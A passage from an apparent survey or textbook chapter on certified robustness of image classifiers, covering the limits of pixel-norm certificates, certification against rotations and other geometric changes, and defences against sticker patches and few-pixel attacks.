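An attacker who can choose the starting input may not need to alter it. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the network makes a mistake. This takes about five tries on average against a CIFAR-10 network with 80% ordinary accuracy, which is typical of the best certified networks at an L-infinity radius of 2/255, and about twenty against a network with 95% accuracy. A defence that lowers ordinary accuracy therefore makes this attack easier, even if it allows more inputs to be certified.

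An attacker may also have an easier route to the same gain. Papers often justify studying small perturbations with the example of a stop sign that someone has subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows them over. Someone who alters a cheque so that a network reads a larger amount still has to get past a bank employee who compares the picture with the transaction, so an ordinary forgery may be more attractive.

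### Shifting an edge by one pixel

In the example of the pirated boxing match, the pirate controls the whole video file and gains if the filter fails to recognise it, so any wrong answer will do. The pirate has to start from this match but can make visible changes, because viewers want to watch it and will put up with them. Real pirates crop the picture or film a television screen. One of the mildest changes they could make is to cut a single column of pixels from one side, which shifts the rest of the picture by one pixel.

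To see how large such a shift is, take a 28 × 28 image whose left half is black (0) and whose right half is white (1). Moving the edge one pixel to the left turns one column of 28 pixels from black to white and leaves all the others alone. The distances are:

- 1 in L-infinity, the largest distance possible between two images.
- $\sqrt{28}$, or about 5.3, in L2.
- 28 in both L1 and L0.

A person sees the same picture after the shift, but its L-infinity distance of 1 is more than three times the customary MNIST radius of 0.3, and its L2 distance of about 5.3 is more than ten times a radius of 0.5. If the two halves differ by a contrast $c$ instead of 1, the distances are $c$ and $5.3c$. An L-infinity certificate at 0.3 covers the shift only if $c$ is at most 0.3, and an L2 certificate at 0.5 covers it only if $c$ is below about 0.09, when the two halves are nearly the same grey. On a 224 ×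 224 colour image, the same black-to-white shift changes 672 values and has an L2 length of about 26.

A ball large enough to include the shift can also include images of a different digit. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, lists a handwritten 7 and a handwritten 9 that are only 3.21 apart in L2. A ball of radius 5.3 around that 7 contains the 9, so no accurate classifier could have a certificate for that ball. An L0 radius of 28, the number of pixels the shift changes, is also too large. Although the 7 and the 9 differ in 91 pixels, Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by altering only 20.

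The network may well classify the shifted image correctly, but a pixel-norm certificate gives no evidence either way. The user needs either a test on shifted images or a certificate for shifts.

### Distance and human perception

The edge is an example of two pictures that look alike but are far apart. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) cites photographs with the same property. Slight rotations and shifts of two CIFAR-10 pictures changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each and moved each picture an L2 distance of at least 15.8, but the animals remained easy to recognise.

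Sharif and colleagues then tested the converse, whether two pictures that are close together always look alike. They asked 399 people to label 25 small images each with one of ten classes. For each norm, one group saw original images, and another saw images altered to fool a network. A third group saw images altered by a similar amount but designed to mislead people too. The table gives the average share of labels that matched the original class.

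| Norm and images | Size of the change | Originals | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4% to 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L2 row is the cleanest comparison. Every altered image in it is exactly 6 away from its original, but people got 89% right in one group and 57% in the other, so the length of a change doesn't determine what people see.

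An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times a typical certified radius of 0.5, and an L-infinity distance of 0.1 is more than three times a typical radius of 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that people might not be fooled at lower thresholds. Their result is a reason to distrust norms as a measure of similarity, but it does not show that an L2 ball of radius 0.5 contains pictures that people would label differently.

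### Certificates for a wrong class

A certificate issued while a system is running gives a useful guarantee against an attacker who stays within the radius. Mangal and colleagues explain that if an attacker has moved an input by less than the radius certified at the altered input, the original lies inside the certified ball, so the network gives both inputs the same answer and the attack fails.

A change longer than the certified radius can move the input into a wrong class, and the altered input can still receive a certificate, as happened with the linear classifier in the first section. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that such changes can be hard to notice. Its altered images differ from the originals by smooth patterns of light and dark that have a large norm. One smoothed ImageNet classifier labelled an altered picture of a black swan as a hook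 and certified that label. The paper gives examples to support its claim that the images look natural, but it doesn't test the claim on human observers.

Against smoothed classifiers, the attack succeeded on 98.5% of the images on which the classifier did not abstain, even when Ghiasi and colleagues restricted it to grey-scale changes. Without that restriction it always succeeded. The certified L2 radii were as follows:

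| Images | σ | Mean radius, originals | Mean radius, altered images with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered images have larger radii on average. That holds for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet their radii are clearly smaller at the two higher noise levels. To save computation, the team tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes for each ImageNet image, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

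The attack also worked on networks trained with CROWN-IBP for L-infinity certificates on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 8/255, about 33% of the altered images received a wrong label with a certificate, while only 28% to 29% of the originals received the right label with one. At 2/255, the paper's table gives 46% to 50% for the altered images, but the text gives "roughly 15%".

All these certificates are valid, so a large radius is not evidence that an input is unaltered. A monitor that rejects inputs with small radii would help little against the CIFAR-10 attack. On ImageNet it would catch some altered images but also reject many untouched ones, since the radii in the two groups overlap. Cullen and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper that a missing certificate is the only reliable warning a certification method gives.

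### Certificates as information for attackers

A certificate marks out a region that an attacker doesn't need to search. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that uses this information and compares it with existing attacks on smoothed classifiers. One of these is projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that follows the model's gradients in small steps.

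On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the new attack succeeded on 91% of images and PGD on 92%. The median successful change had an L2 length of 0.83 with the new attack and 0.92 with PGD, and the new attack took a quarter of the time. On ImageNet the median lengths were 1.14 and 2.05, but these cover only the successes, and the new attack succeeded on only 63% of images, compared with 82% for PGD. Some of this larger gap may come from images on which PGD needed a long change and the new attack failed.

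The attack leaves every certificate valid, because all the changes it finds lie outside the certified balls. On CIFAR-10 it makes successful changes about a tenth smaller, which helps an attacker who must keep changes small to avoid detection but would do little for the video pirate.

Withholding only the radius doesn't prevent this, because anyone who knows the class probabilities and σ can calculate it. The attack still outperformed the others when it had only an estimate of σ. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing only the predicted class. The operator can keep the radii in an internal log for monitoring and audits. A determined attacker could still train an imitation of the model and attack that, but this would take more effort.

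### The case for norm certificates

Mangal and colleagues defend norm certification even though they accept that attackers can leave the ball. They also acknowledge the opposite criticism, that the norm-bounded threat model assumes full control of the input by letting the attacker set every pixel separately. Someone standing in front of a camera doesn't have that control. The physical attacks they list, such as patterned glasses, T-shirts and patches on stop signs, are mostly large, visible changes. They defend norm certification with three other arguments.

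Norm robustness is a minimum requirement, which is hard to dispute when the radius is small enough that a changed answer is plainly a fault. But meeting this requirement usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and Gilmer and colleagues argue that more errors on those inputs should count as less security.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagrees. He argues that the usual test set does not represent deployment either, and that an error an attacker can easily find and repeat may do more harm than a larger number of scattered errors. He thinks the right balance depends on how often attackers appear. In a comparison the paper reproduces, one defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

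The same calculation works for a certified network. Suppose an undefended network classifies 95% of ordinary inputs correctly and none of the attacked ones, while a certified network classifies 80% of ordinary inputs and at least 65% of attacked ones correctly. The certified network's figures are close to the best CIFAR-10 results at 2/255. If a share $q$ of the inputs comes from attackers who stay inside the ball, the certified network gains at least $65q$ percentage points of overall accuracy from the attacked inputs and loses $15(1-q)$ from the rest. Its overall accuracy is higher whenever $q$ is above 15/80, or about 19%. This treats all errors as equally harmful. A bank that loses far more from an exploited error than from an accidental one could justify the certified network at a much lower $q$. Attackers who leave the ball don't count towards $q$, because the certificates don't cover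 them.

**Nobody has an exact description of "pictures that look the same".** A proof needs an exact description of the inputs it covers. Using a second network to judge similarity would not help, since an attacker could fool both networks at once. Sharif and colleagues give evidence of how hard similarity is to define, using SSIM, a common image similarity score with a maximum of 1. A picture of a horse scored only 0.36 against a slightly shifted and rotated copy, while two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, and a portrait scored 0.95 against a version with another actor's face.

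This argument supports certifying a precisely defined set, but the set doesn't have to be a pixel-norm ball. "Every shift of up to two pixels" is just as precise and is closer to the threat from the video pirate.

**Norm-based methods carry over to other changes.** Mangal and colleagues point out that one can describe a rotation by its angle and place a ball around the angle instead of the pixels. The same proof techniques then apply, although each new kind of change needs its own certificate. A network that resists small pixel changes may also resist other changes that its certificate doesn't cover. Mangal and colleagues cite studies that found such benefits, including better performance on unfamiliar data, but other results are less encouraging.

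### Other attacks and bad weather

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy originally intended norm-bounded changes as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solutions would apply more widely. Gilmer and colleagues tested whether they did, using the best-known robust MNIST network of the time. Its developers had trained it against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, and nobody had broken it within that limit. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background, leaving the digit and its immediate surroundings unchanged, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image also caused misclassification, usually within about six tries and without any knowledge of the network.

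This network was adversarially trained and had no certificates, but certificates at radius 0.3 would not have covered these changes. A larger radius would not have solved the problem, because the altered images are so far from the originals in every norm that a ball large enough to contain them would also contain images of other digits.

*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on certified networks. It reports that a network certified in L-infinity may have no certificate in L2, and vice versa, and that its robustness to geometric changes and patches is low. On CIFAR-10, training for several norms together raised robustness to 6.8% for geometric changes and 16.0% for patches, although neither was used in training. Training for more norms therefore helps, but robustness to both remains low. *Transfer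 of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) had already argued that no single, simply defined kind of change is likely to capture what a deployed model will face.

Common corruptions such as snow, rain, blur and fog don't come from an attacker, but they can be very large in norm. A white snowflake in front of a dark part of a road sign changes some pixels by almost the full range, about thirty times an L-infinity radius of 8/255. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) notes that models trained only on clean images can lose more than half their accuracy under natural corruptions. As remedies, it compares ordinary data augmentation with training on images to which a generator has added realistic snow or rain. The methods it lists do not include certified training.

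*CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark that compares certified training methods under equal conditions, concludes that certified training "has the potential" to improve performance on data unlike the training set. That is a reason to test certified training on such data, but it is much weaker evidence than a measured improvement on pictures taken in snow. A developer who needs a network to work in snow should test it on such pictures.

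Such a test should compare accuracy on the corrupted images as well as the drop from clean images. Suppose snow reduces a certified network's accuracy from 80% to 60% and an ordinary network's from 95% to 65%. The certified network makes more mistakes on the snowy images (40% against 35%), even though it looks more robust because its accuracy drops by 20 points rather than 30.

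## Certifying rotations, lighting and other structured changes

A slight rotation can move a photograph outside any useful norm ball, but a certificate can cover a range of angles instead. If $T_\theta(x)$ is the image $x$ rotated by $\theta$, the claim for rotations of up to 10° is

$$\forall \theta \in [-10^\circ, 10^\circ]:\quad F(T_\theta(x)) = F(x).$$

The same formula works for scale, brightness, blur or camera position, and $\theta$ can be a list of numbers if several of these vary together. Such changes are called semantic perturbations because they usually preserve the subject of the image. The user still has to check that the correct class stays the same over the whole range, since a 6 rotated by 180° is a 9. This is much easier to judge for an angle than for an L2 radius.

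Rotation has one parameter, the angle, so the rotated versions of an image form a curve in the space of images. A certificate for rotations therefore doesn't cover a rotated image with one altered pixel.

If the set of allowed changes is finite, running the network on every resulting image is enough to certify the prediction. For example, shifting an image by up to two whole pixels in each direction gives 5 × 5 = 25 images to test. A rotation angle can take infinitely many values, so testing a thousand of them leaves the angles in between unchecked.

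### Why a box around the rotated images is loose

The simplest approach finds the darkest and brightest values each pixel takes over the range of angles and gives the resulting box to an ordinary verifier. But the box also contains images that no rotation can produce.

A sliding line is a simpler example than a rotation. Suppose a white line, one pixel wide, moves to the right across a black background by a fraction $t$ of a pixel. Image software interpolates, so the pixel the line is leaving has the value $p = 1 - t$ and the pixel it is entering has the value $q = t$. Let the network's margin be $p + q - 0.5$. Wherever the line is, $p + q = 1$ and the margin is 0.5. But the box lets $p$ and $q$ each take any value from 0 to 1, so it includes the image where both are 0 and the line has vanished. The margin for that image is −0.5. When a handwritten digit rotates, a stroke sweeps across many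 pixels, and the box contains images in which much of the stroke is missing.

Bounding each pixel as a function of the parameter solves the problem. With $p = 1 - t$ and $q = t$, the margin is $(1 - t) + t - 0.5 = 0.5$ for every $t$. Linear relaxation uses the same idea inside the network, and here it starts before the first layer.

### Lines above and below each pixel

To find a pixel's value after a rotation, software turns the pixel's position back into the original image and takes a weighted average of the four pixels around that point. As the angle changes, the point moves along an arc and the value follows a curve. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, enclose this curve between two straight lines. Their system, DeepG, finds the lower line in three steps, which they illustrate with one pixel and angles $\varphi$ from 0 to π/4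 (45°):

1. Compute the pixel's value at a few sample angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians it is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. Linear programming then finds the line that fits most closely below these samples, $1.07 - 0.90\varphi$.
2. Bound how far this line rises above the true curve between the samples. It clearly does so at $\varphi = 0$, where the line is at 1.07 and no pixel can exceed 1. A limit on the curve's slope turns a finite search into a bound for all angles, in this case 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02.
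3. Lower the line by 0.10. The result, $0.97 - 0.90\varphi$, holds at every angle in the range.

A program that stopped after the first step would produce convincing but invalid certificates, because its lines would hold only at the sampled angles.

DeepG certified 87.8% of MNIST images against rotations of up to 30° either way, while the box method certified 7.1%. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, DeepG certified 87.8% and the box method 28.4%. For MNIST shifts of up to two pixels, including fractional shifts, DeepG certified 77.0% and the box method 0%.

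These percentages exclude images that the network misclassified without any rotation. The CIFAR-10 network was 71.2% accurate, so its verified robust accuracy is about 62.5%. Random rotations made it misclassify 10.8% of the images it had classified correctly, so only one or two in a hundred were neither verified as robust nor shown to be vulnerable.

DeepG certified 12.0% of images against two-pixel shifts with an ordinary MNIST network. Training on shifted images raised this to 46.5%, and adding adversarial training against L-infinity changes raised it to 77.0%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Balunović and colleagues explain that adversarial training helps because the gap between the two bounding lines affects the network like pixel noise.

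### Splitting the range

Over a short range of angles the curve is nearly straight, so the lines fit it better. Even boxes can work if the range is split into short enough pieces. For the sliding line, a box over a piece of width $w$ guarantees a margin of at least $0.5 - w$, so three equal pieces are enough to certify the whole range.

The full range is certified if every piece is certified and the pieces leave no gaps. Covering −10° to 10° in half-degree pieces takes 40 verifier calls. A second parameter with 20 pieces raises the total to 800, and a third of the same size raises it to 16,000. If a piece fails, the user can split it or leave it out of the stated range.

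Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues made splitting much faster in *Certified geometric robustness* (2026). They work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Their tool, Super-DeepG, keeps DeepG's three steps but replaces the linear programming with a formula and the search with a fixed grid, so a graphics processor can handle all the pixels at once.

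On MNIST with rotations of up to 30°, Super-DeepG certified 86% of images using ten 6° pieces and 98% using sixty 1° pieces. The 98% includes every image the network classified correctly. DeepG certified the same share but took 211 seconds per image, compared with 0.40 for Super-DeepG. Some of that difference comes from the hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

Shorter pieces also worked better than more elaborate bounds. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses several line segments per bound instead of one. With 6° pieces, it certified 91% of the MNIST images, five points more than Super-DeepG, but took a published 28.3 seconds per image. With 1° pieces, Super-DeepG certified 98% and was faster.

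However, splitting did not always make up for loose bounds. FGV, an earlier tool, uses boxes and relies on very short pieces. On a CIFAR-10 network not trained for it, FGV certified 23% of images against 10° rotations, whether it used one million pieces or ten million. Super-DeepG certified 65% with twenty pieces. On a network trained for FGV, both tools certified 63% in about a second.

Super-DeepG also certified 18% of Tiny ImageNet images for rotations of up to 5°, using a network that had no geometric training. The sample had only 100 images, so the standard error is about 4 percentage points. The tool handles classification, but the runway application needs object detection, which Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues name as their next step.

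Neighbouring pieces often have similar proofs, so a verifier can sometimes reuse one. It stores a set of values at a middle layer for which the rest of the proof is known to succeed. If a later piece's values at that layer all fall inside the set, the verifier skips the remaining layers. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, found that the benefit varies widely with the network and its training, and that the extra work can make verification slower.

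### Voting over random rotations

Randomized smoothing can also be applied to a transformation's parameter, such as the angle of rotation. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, rotate the image by many random angles and choose the class predicted most often. If applying two transformations in a row always gives the same result as one transformation with the sum of their parameters, the radius formula for Gaussian noise still holds, with the radius in degrees for rotations. With a standard deviation of 30° and 84.1% of predictions agreeing, the certified radius would be 30°, regardless of how many pixels the image has.

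Brightness changes meet this condition, since adding 0.1 and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3. But this holds only if pixel values can go beyond white. If the software cuts values off at 1, then brightening a pixel of 0.9 by 0.2 and darkening it by the same amount gives 0.8 instead of the original 0.9.

Rotations of a digital image don't compose exactly, because each one involves interpolation, which blurs the image slightly. Two rotations of 15° therefore don't give quite the same picture as one of 30°, and rotating a picture back doesn't restore the original. This creates a problem for inference-time certification, which starts from a received image that may already have been changed. A norm ball around that image contains the original if the change was within the radius, but the set of further rotations of a rotated image may not contain the original. Proving that the model gives the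 same answer for all those rotations therefore doesn't show that it would have given that answer for the original.

Fischer and colleagues deal with this by bounding the interpolation error, which is the L2 distance between an image rotated in two steps and the same image rotated in one. They then add ordinary pixel noise to make each vote stable against changes of that size. The number of network runs is the number of random rotations times the number of noisy copies of each, which on MNIST is 200 times 10,000, or two million.

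One way to get the error bound is to estimate it from training images. The bound should then hold for most new images, for example 99% of them. Another way is to work backwards from the received image, compute a range for each pixel that covers every possible original, and bound the error over all those originals. This gives a guarantee for the individual image, but it takes more computation and the bound is looser.

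With the estimated bound, they certified 85% of MNIST images, 25% of CIFAR-10 images, 6% of ImageNet images and 50% of images from a ten-class version of ImageNet for rotations of up to 30°. These are corrected figures, because a bug affected those in the conference version. For both ImageNet datasets, finding the largest error took too much computation, so the team used the largest error among ten random samples. They acknowledge that those certificates formally hold only against random attacks.

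### A chain of L2 balls

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, avoid random rotations when they certify against rotation. They cover the curve of rotated images with L2 balls:

1. Rotate the original by each of many closely spaced angles.
2. Use Gaussian pixel noise to certify an L2 ball around each rotated image.
3. Prove that every angle in between gives an image inside one of the balls.

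The last step uses a finer grid of angles and a Lipschitz bound on how fast the image changes. It doesn't involve the network, so its result can be reused across networks. On CIFAR-10, the step took less than two seconds per image with 556 angles and 200 finer points between neighbouring angles.

Sliding a line 28 pixels tall by a fraction $t$ of a pixel changes 56 pixels by $t$ each, an L2 distance of about $7.5t$. A ball of radius 0.5 therefore covers shifts of up to about 0.067 of a pixel in each direction, and eight balls cover a shift of one pixel.

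The table gives verified robust accuracy against rotation. The networks differ, so it compares complete systems and not just proof methods.

| Images | Range | Linear bounds | Fischer and colleagues | Li, Rimanic and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±30° | 98% (Super-DeepG) | 85% | 97.4%, at ±50° |
| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 65% (Super-DeepG) | 30% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ±30° | 10.6% (DeepG) | 25% | 63.6% |
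| ImageNet | ±30° | No result | 6% | 30.4% |

The lower figures for Fischer and colleagues partly reflect a harder task. Their method can certify a received image that an attacker has already rotated. In one test on 100 such MNIST images, it showed that the answer was correct and the same as for the original in 91 cases. The results in the other two columns start from the unrotated test image, which a deployed system doesn't have.

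To certify against brightness changes, Li, Rimanic and colleagues take a vote of the network's predictions on copies of the image with randomly changed brightness, as the condition on sums allows. They certified 70.0% of ImageNet images for changes of up to 40%. By comparison, attacks within that range cut an undefended network's accuracy from 74.4% to 18.4%.

The geometric results on ImageNet are less impressive. Under the strongest rotation attacks the team tried, the smoothed classifier kept 37.8% accuracy and the undefended one 37.0%. Under attacks that scaled the image by up to 30%, the smoothed classifier kept only 36.4%, compared with 49.8% for the undefended one. The smoothed classifier did have a certified accuracy of 26.4%, while the undefended one had no certificate.

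*GSmooth* (2022) objects that both smoothing methods are limited to simple transformations whose mathematical properties are easy to analyse.

### Camera motion

If a camera rolls around its viewing direction, the picture rotates, and a rotation certificate applies except near the borders. Moving the camera sideways shifts near objects more than distant ones. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a movement of 0.1 metres shifts an object 5 metres away by 10 pixels and an object 50 metres away by 1 pixel. The movement may also reveal something that was hidden. No formula applied to the flat picture can reproduce these changes, so the certificate needs the depth of every point or a three-dimensional model of the scene.

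Given such a model, the image is a function of six numbers, three for the camera's position and three for its orientation. The methods for rotation then apply in principle, but splitting each number's range into 20 pieces would take 64 million verifier calls. Smoothing avoids most of that growth. Ladner and colleagues cite one method that smooths over the camera's motion and another that smooths over the pixels. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) covers controllers that act on camera images, where the user cares about where the vehicle goes rather than about a class label.

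### Sets from a generative model

Dusk, wet asphalt and wear on a road sign have no known simple formula, but a generative model can be used instead. Developers train a network $G$ on photographs of the conditions they care about, so that it turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image. Feeding that image into the classifier $F$ creates one larger network, $F(G(z))$, whose input is $z$. An ordinary verifier can then prove that the classifier's answer is constant over a box of values for $z$.

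Ladner and colleagues list a 2021 paper that applies generative models to the verification of image-based controllers. The approach replaces thousands of pixel values with a few inputs, which makes splitting practical again, but the verifier has to bound the generator as well as the classifier. The certificate covers only images that $G$ can produce. Real photographs seldom match one of these images exactly, so even the user's original photograph may lie outside the certified set.

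### Testing the assumptions

A rotation certificate assumes that its formula matches the physical change. To test this, one can photograph an object, turn it by a measured 10°, photograph it again, and compare the second picture with the computed rotation of the first. Sensor noise, shadows and the lens will always cause some differences. The certificate therefore needs an allowance larger than the measured differences around every transformed image.

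Li, Rimanic and colleagues certify such an allowance to cover an attacker who performs the transformation imprecisely. For ImageNet rotations of up to 30° with brightness changes of up to 20%, adding an L2 allowance of 0.05 reduced the certified share only from 26.8% to 26.6%. But 0.05 is tiny for an image of this size, since rounding a rotated 224 × 224 colour image to whole grey levels typically moves it by an L2 distance of about 0.4. An allowance that covered a second photograph would have to be much larger, and would probably reduce the certified share by more than 0.2 points.

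**A certificate covers changes only in the parameters it lists.** Separate certificates for rotation and brightness don't cover an image that is both rotated and darker, so changes that occur together need a joint certificate. You can find missing parameters by taking photographs from real use, finding the parameter values that bring the computed image closest to each one, and examining the remaining differences. If these are large and have a pattern, such as a shadow along one edge, another parameter is varying. You can also compare the fitted values with the certified range to check whether it is wide enough.

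Developers can test whether the generative model covers the real variation by using photographs kept out of its training. For each photograph, they search for the $z$ that brings $G(z)$ closest to it, then check that $z$ lies in the certified box and that the remaining distance is within the allowance. If 300 randomly chosen photographs all pass, the developers can be 95% confident that at least 99% of photographs from the same source would pass. If the photographs were all taken in summer, the result doesn't support the same conclusion about photographs with snow.

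## Certifying against patches and changes to a few pixels

In 2017 Brown and colleagues showed that an attacker can make a classifier misread an object by attaching a small printed picture to it. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues made classifiers misread stop signs by putting stickers on them. Norm balls describe these attacks poorly, because a sticker can turn a black pixel white, the largest possible L-infinity change, while leaving most of the photograph unchanged. A certificate against stickers therefore covers changes to a limited part of the image, whatever values the changed pixels take.

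### The few-pixel set and the patch set

The few-pixel set, or L0 set, contains every image that differs from $x$ in at most $\rho$ pixels. The attacker chooses the pixels and their new values. For colour images, *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) counts a pixel once even if all three of its colour values change.

In the patch set, the altered pixels have to lie together. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, write it as

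$$\{\, r \odot x + (1 - r) \odot x' \;:\; r \in R,\ x' \in X \,\}.$$

Here $r$ is a grid with 0 inside the patch and 1 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $R$ is the set of allowed patches, such as all 5 × 5 squares. The patched image has the original pixels outside the patch and those of an arbitrary image $x'$ inside it.

A 5 × 5 patch alters at most 25 pixels, so an L0 certificate for 25 pixels covers it. A patch certificate is much easier to get, for two reasons. A 28 × 28 image has only 24 × 24 = 576 positions for the patch, but about $10^{47}$ ways to choose 25 pixels. A single mask can also hide a whole patch and leave most of the picture visible, which is impossible if the altered pixels are scattered.

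### Hiding most of the pixels at random

Levine and Feizi's method, randomized ablation, is a form of randomized smoothing that hides pixels instead of adding noise:

1. Choose $k$ pixels at random and hide all the others.
2. Classify what remains with a network trained on such images.
3. Repeat many times and return the most common answer.

Suppose an attacker alters 8 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, and each sample keeps 45 pixels. A sample that contains none of the altered pixels is the same before and after the attack, so its vote cannot change. The chance that a sample contains at least one of them is

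$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{776}{45}\Big/\binom{784}{45} \approx 0.38.$$

In the worst case, the attacker turns all of these votes against the top class. The top class therefore needs a probability above 0.5 + 0.38 = 0.88 on the original image to keep more than half the votes. As with Gaussian smoothing, the algorithm estimates this probability by sampling and uses a lower confidence bound.

Keeping more pixels makes each sample easier to classify but also more likely to contain an altered pixel. When $k = 45$ pixels are kept, no image can have a certificate for more than 11 altered pixels, because with 12 the chance that a sample contains an altered pixel exceeds one half. With $k = 100$ the limit is 5. With $k = 5$ the limit is far higher, but the classifier gets only 32% of the test images right.

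The table gives the results with the best median certificates. A median of 8 means that at least half of the test images were correctly classified and certified for any change to 8 pixels.

| Images | Pixels per image | Pixels kept | Accuracy | Accuracy of an undefended network | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 45 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 75 | 78.3% | 93.0% | 7 pixels |
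| ImageNet | 50,176 | 1,000 | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 pixels |

Each of these certificates has a 5% error probability, which is high. But when Levine and Feizi repeated the MNIST and ImageNet tests at 0.1% with more samples, the medians stayed the same.

The classifier's input must also show which pixels are hidden. Levine and Feizi give each grey pixel two values, its brightness $s$ and $1 - s$, and mark a hidden pixel with two zeros, which no real shade produces. Another method from the same year replaced hidden pixels with random values, so its classifier could not distinguish them from real ones. Its median certificate covered only 4 pixels on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet, where it counted each colour value as a separate pixel.

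An attack on 275 MNIST images needed to alter a median of 31 pixels to make the smoothed classifier fail or abstain. Some of the gap between the certified 8 pixels and these 31 may come from altered images that no longer show the original digit, since Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels.

These certificates cover far too few pixels to protect against stickers. A patch covering 2% of an ImageNet picture has about 1,000 pixels, while the median certificate covers changes to 16.

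### Few-pixel proofs without sampling

A deterministic verifier can also prove L0 robustness, but it has to account for every choice of pixels. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, about 80 million triples and about 15.6 billion sets of four. The pixels in each set can take any values, so each set needs its own proof.

Covering designs reduce the number of proofs needed. Suppose an image has six pixels and the attacker can alter any two. There are 15 possible pairs, but each lies inside at least one of the sets {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5, 6} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. If the answer is stable when all four pixels in a set vary freely, it is also stable when any two of them do, so three proofs cover all 15 pairs. Each set defines a box in which its own pixels take their full range and the others stay fixed, and an ordinary L-infinity verifier can handle such a box. If the proof fails for a large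 set, the verifier can try smaller sets that cover the same pairs.

Larger sets require fewer proofs, but each proof is more likely to fail. The best covering also takes a lot of time and memory to compute. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) presents a verifier, CoVerD, that chooses between candidate coverings by predicting how large their sets will be, without building them. It then generates the chosen covering piece by piece during the analysis, which keeps memory use low and lets the proofs run in parallel.

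### Voting over image bands

Levine and Feizi adapted their voting method to patches in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020). The classifier receives one vertical band of the image at a time. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so there are 32 bands of width 4, one starting at each column, and bands that run past the right edge continue from the left edge. The system can classify all 32, so it needs no random sampling, and the certificate has no probability of error.

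In its account of the method, *Filtered-ViT* (2025) states that a patch of width $m$ touches $m + s - 1$ bands of width $s$. A patch 5 pixels wide therefore touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands of width 4. The attacker can move at most 8 votes from the top class to its closest rival, and each moved vote reduces the lead by 2, so a lead above 16 is enough for a certificate. For example, the attacker can reduce a vote of 25 to 7 only to 17 to 15, which leaves the answer unchanged, but can turn a vote of 24 to 8 into a 16 to 16 tie.

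The calculation does not depend on the patch's height, so the same certificate covers a strip 5 pixels wide that runs from top to bottom. A patch 20 pixels wide and 2 high touches 23 of the 32 bands, so no lead is large enough to certify the prediction against it. Horizontal bands would work better for this patch.

Square blocks are an alternative to bands. A 5 × 5 patch touches 64 of the 1,024 possible 4 × 4 blocks, or 6%, compared with 25% of the bands. But a block this size gives the classifier only 16 pixels, while a band gives it 128.

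Basing each vote on so little of the image lowers accuracy. According to Xiang and colleagues, the voting method certified 56.2% of CIFAR-10 images against a patch covering 2.4% of the pixels, with an ordinary accuracy of 83.9%. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, it certified 14.0% of images, with an ordinary accuracy of only 44.4%.

### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, instead shows the classifier almost the whole image. It covers part of the image with a mask, classifies the rest, and repeats this with masks in different places. The masks have to be placed so that at least one hides the entire patch, wherever the attacker puts it.

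Along one axis, masks that start $s$ pixels apart must be at least $p + s - 1$ pixels wide to guarantee this for a patch of width $p$. A 32 × 32 pixel patch covers about 2% of a 224 × 224 image. For a patch of that size, a 6 × 6 grid of masks that start 33 pixels apart needs masks of 64 × 64 pixels, each hiding about 8% of the image.

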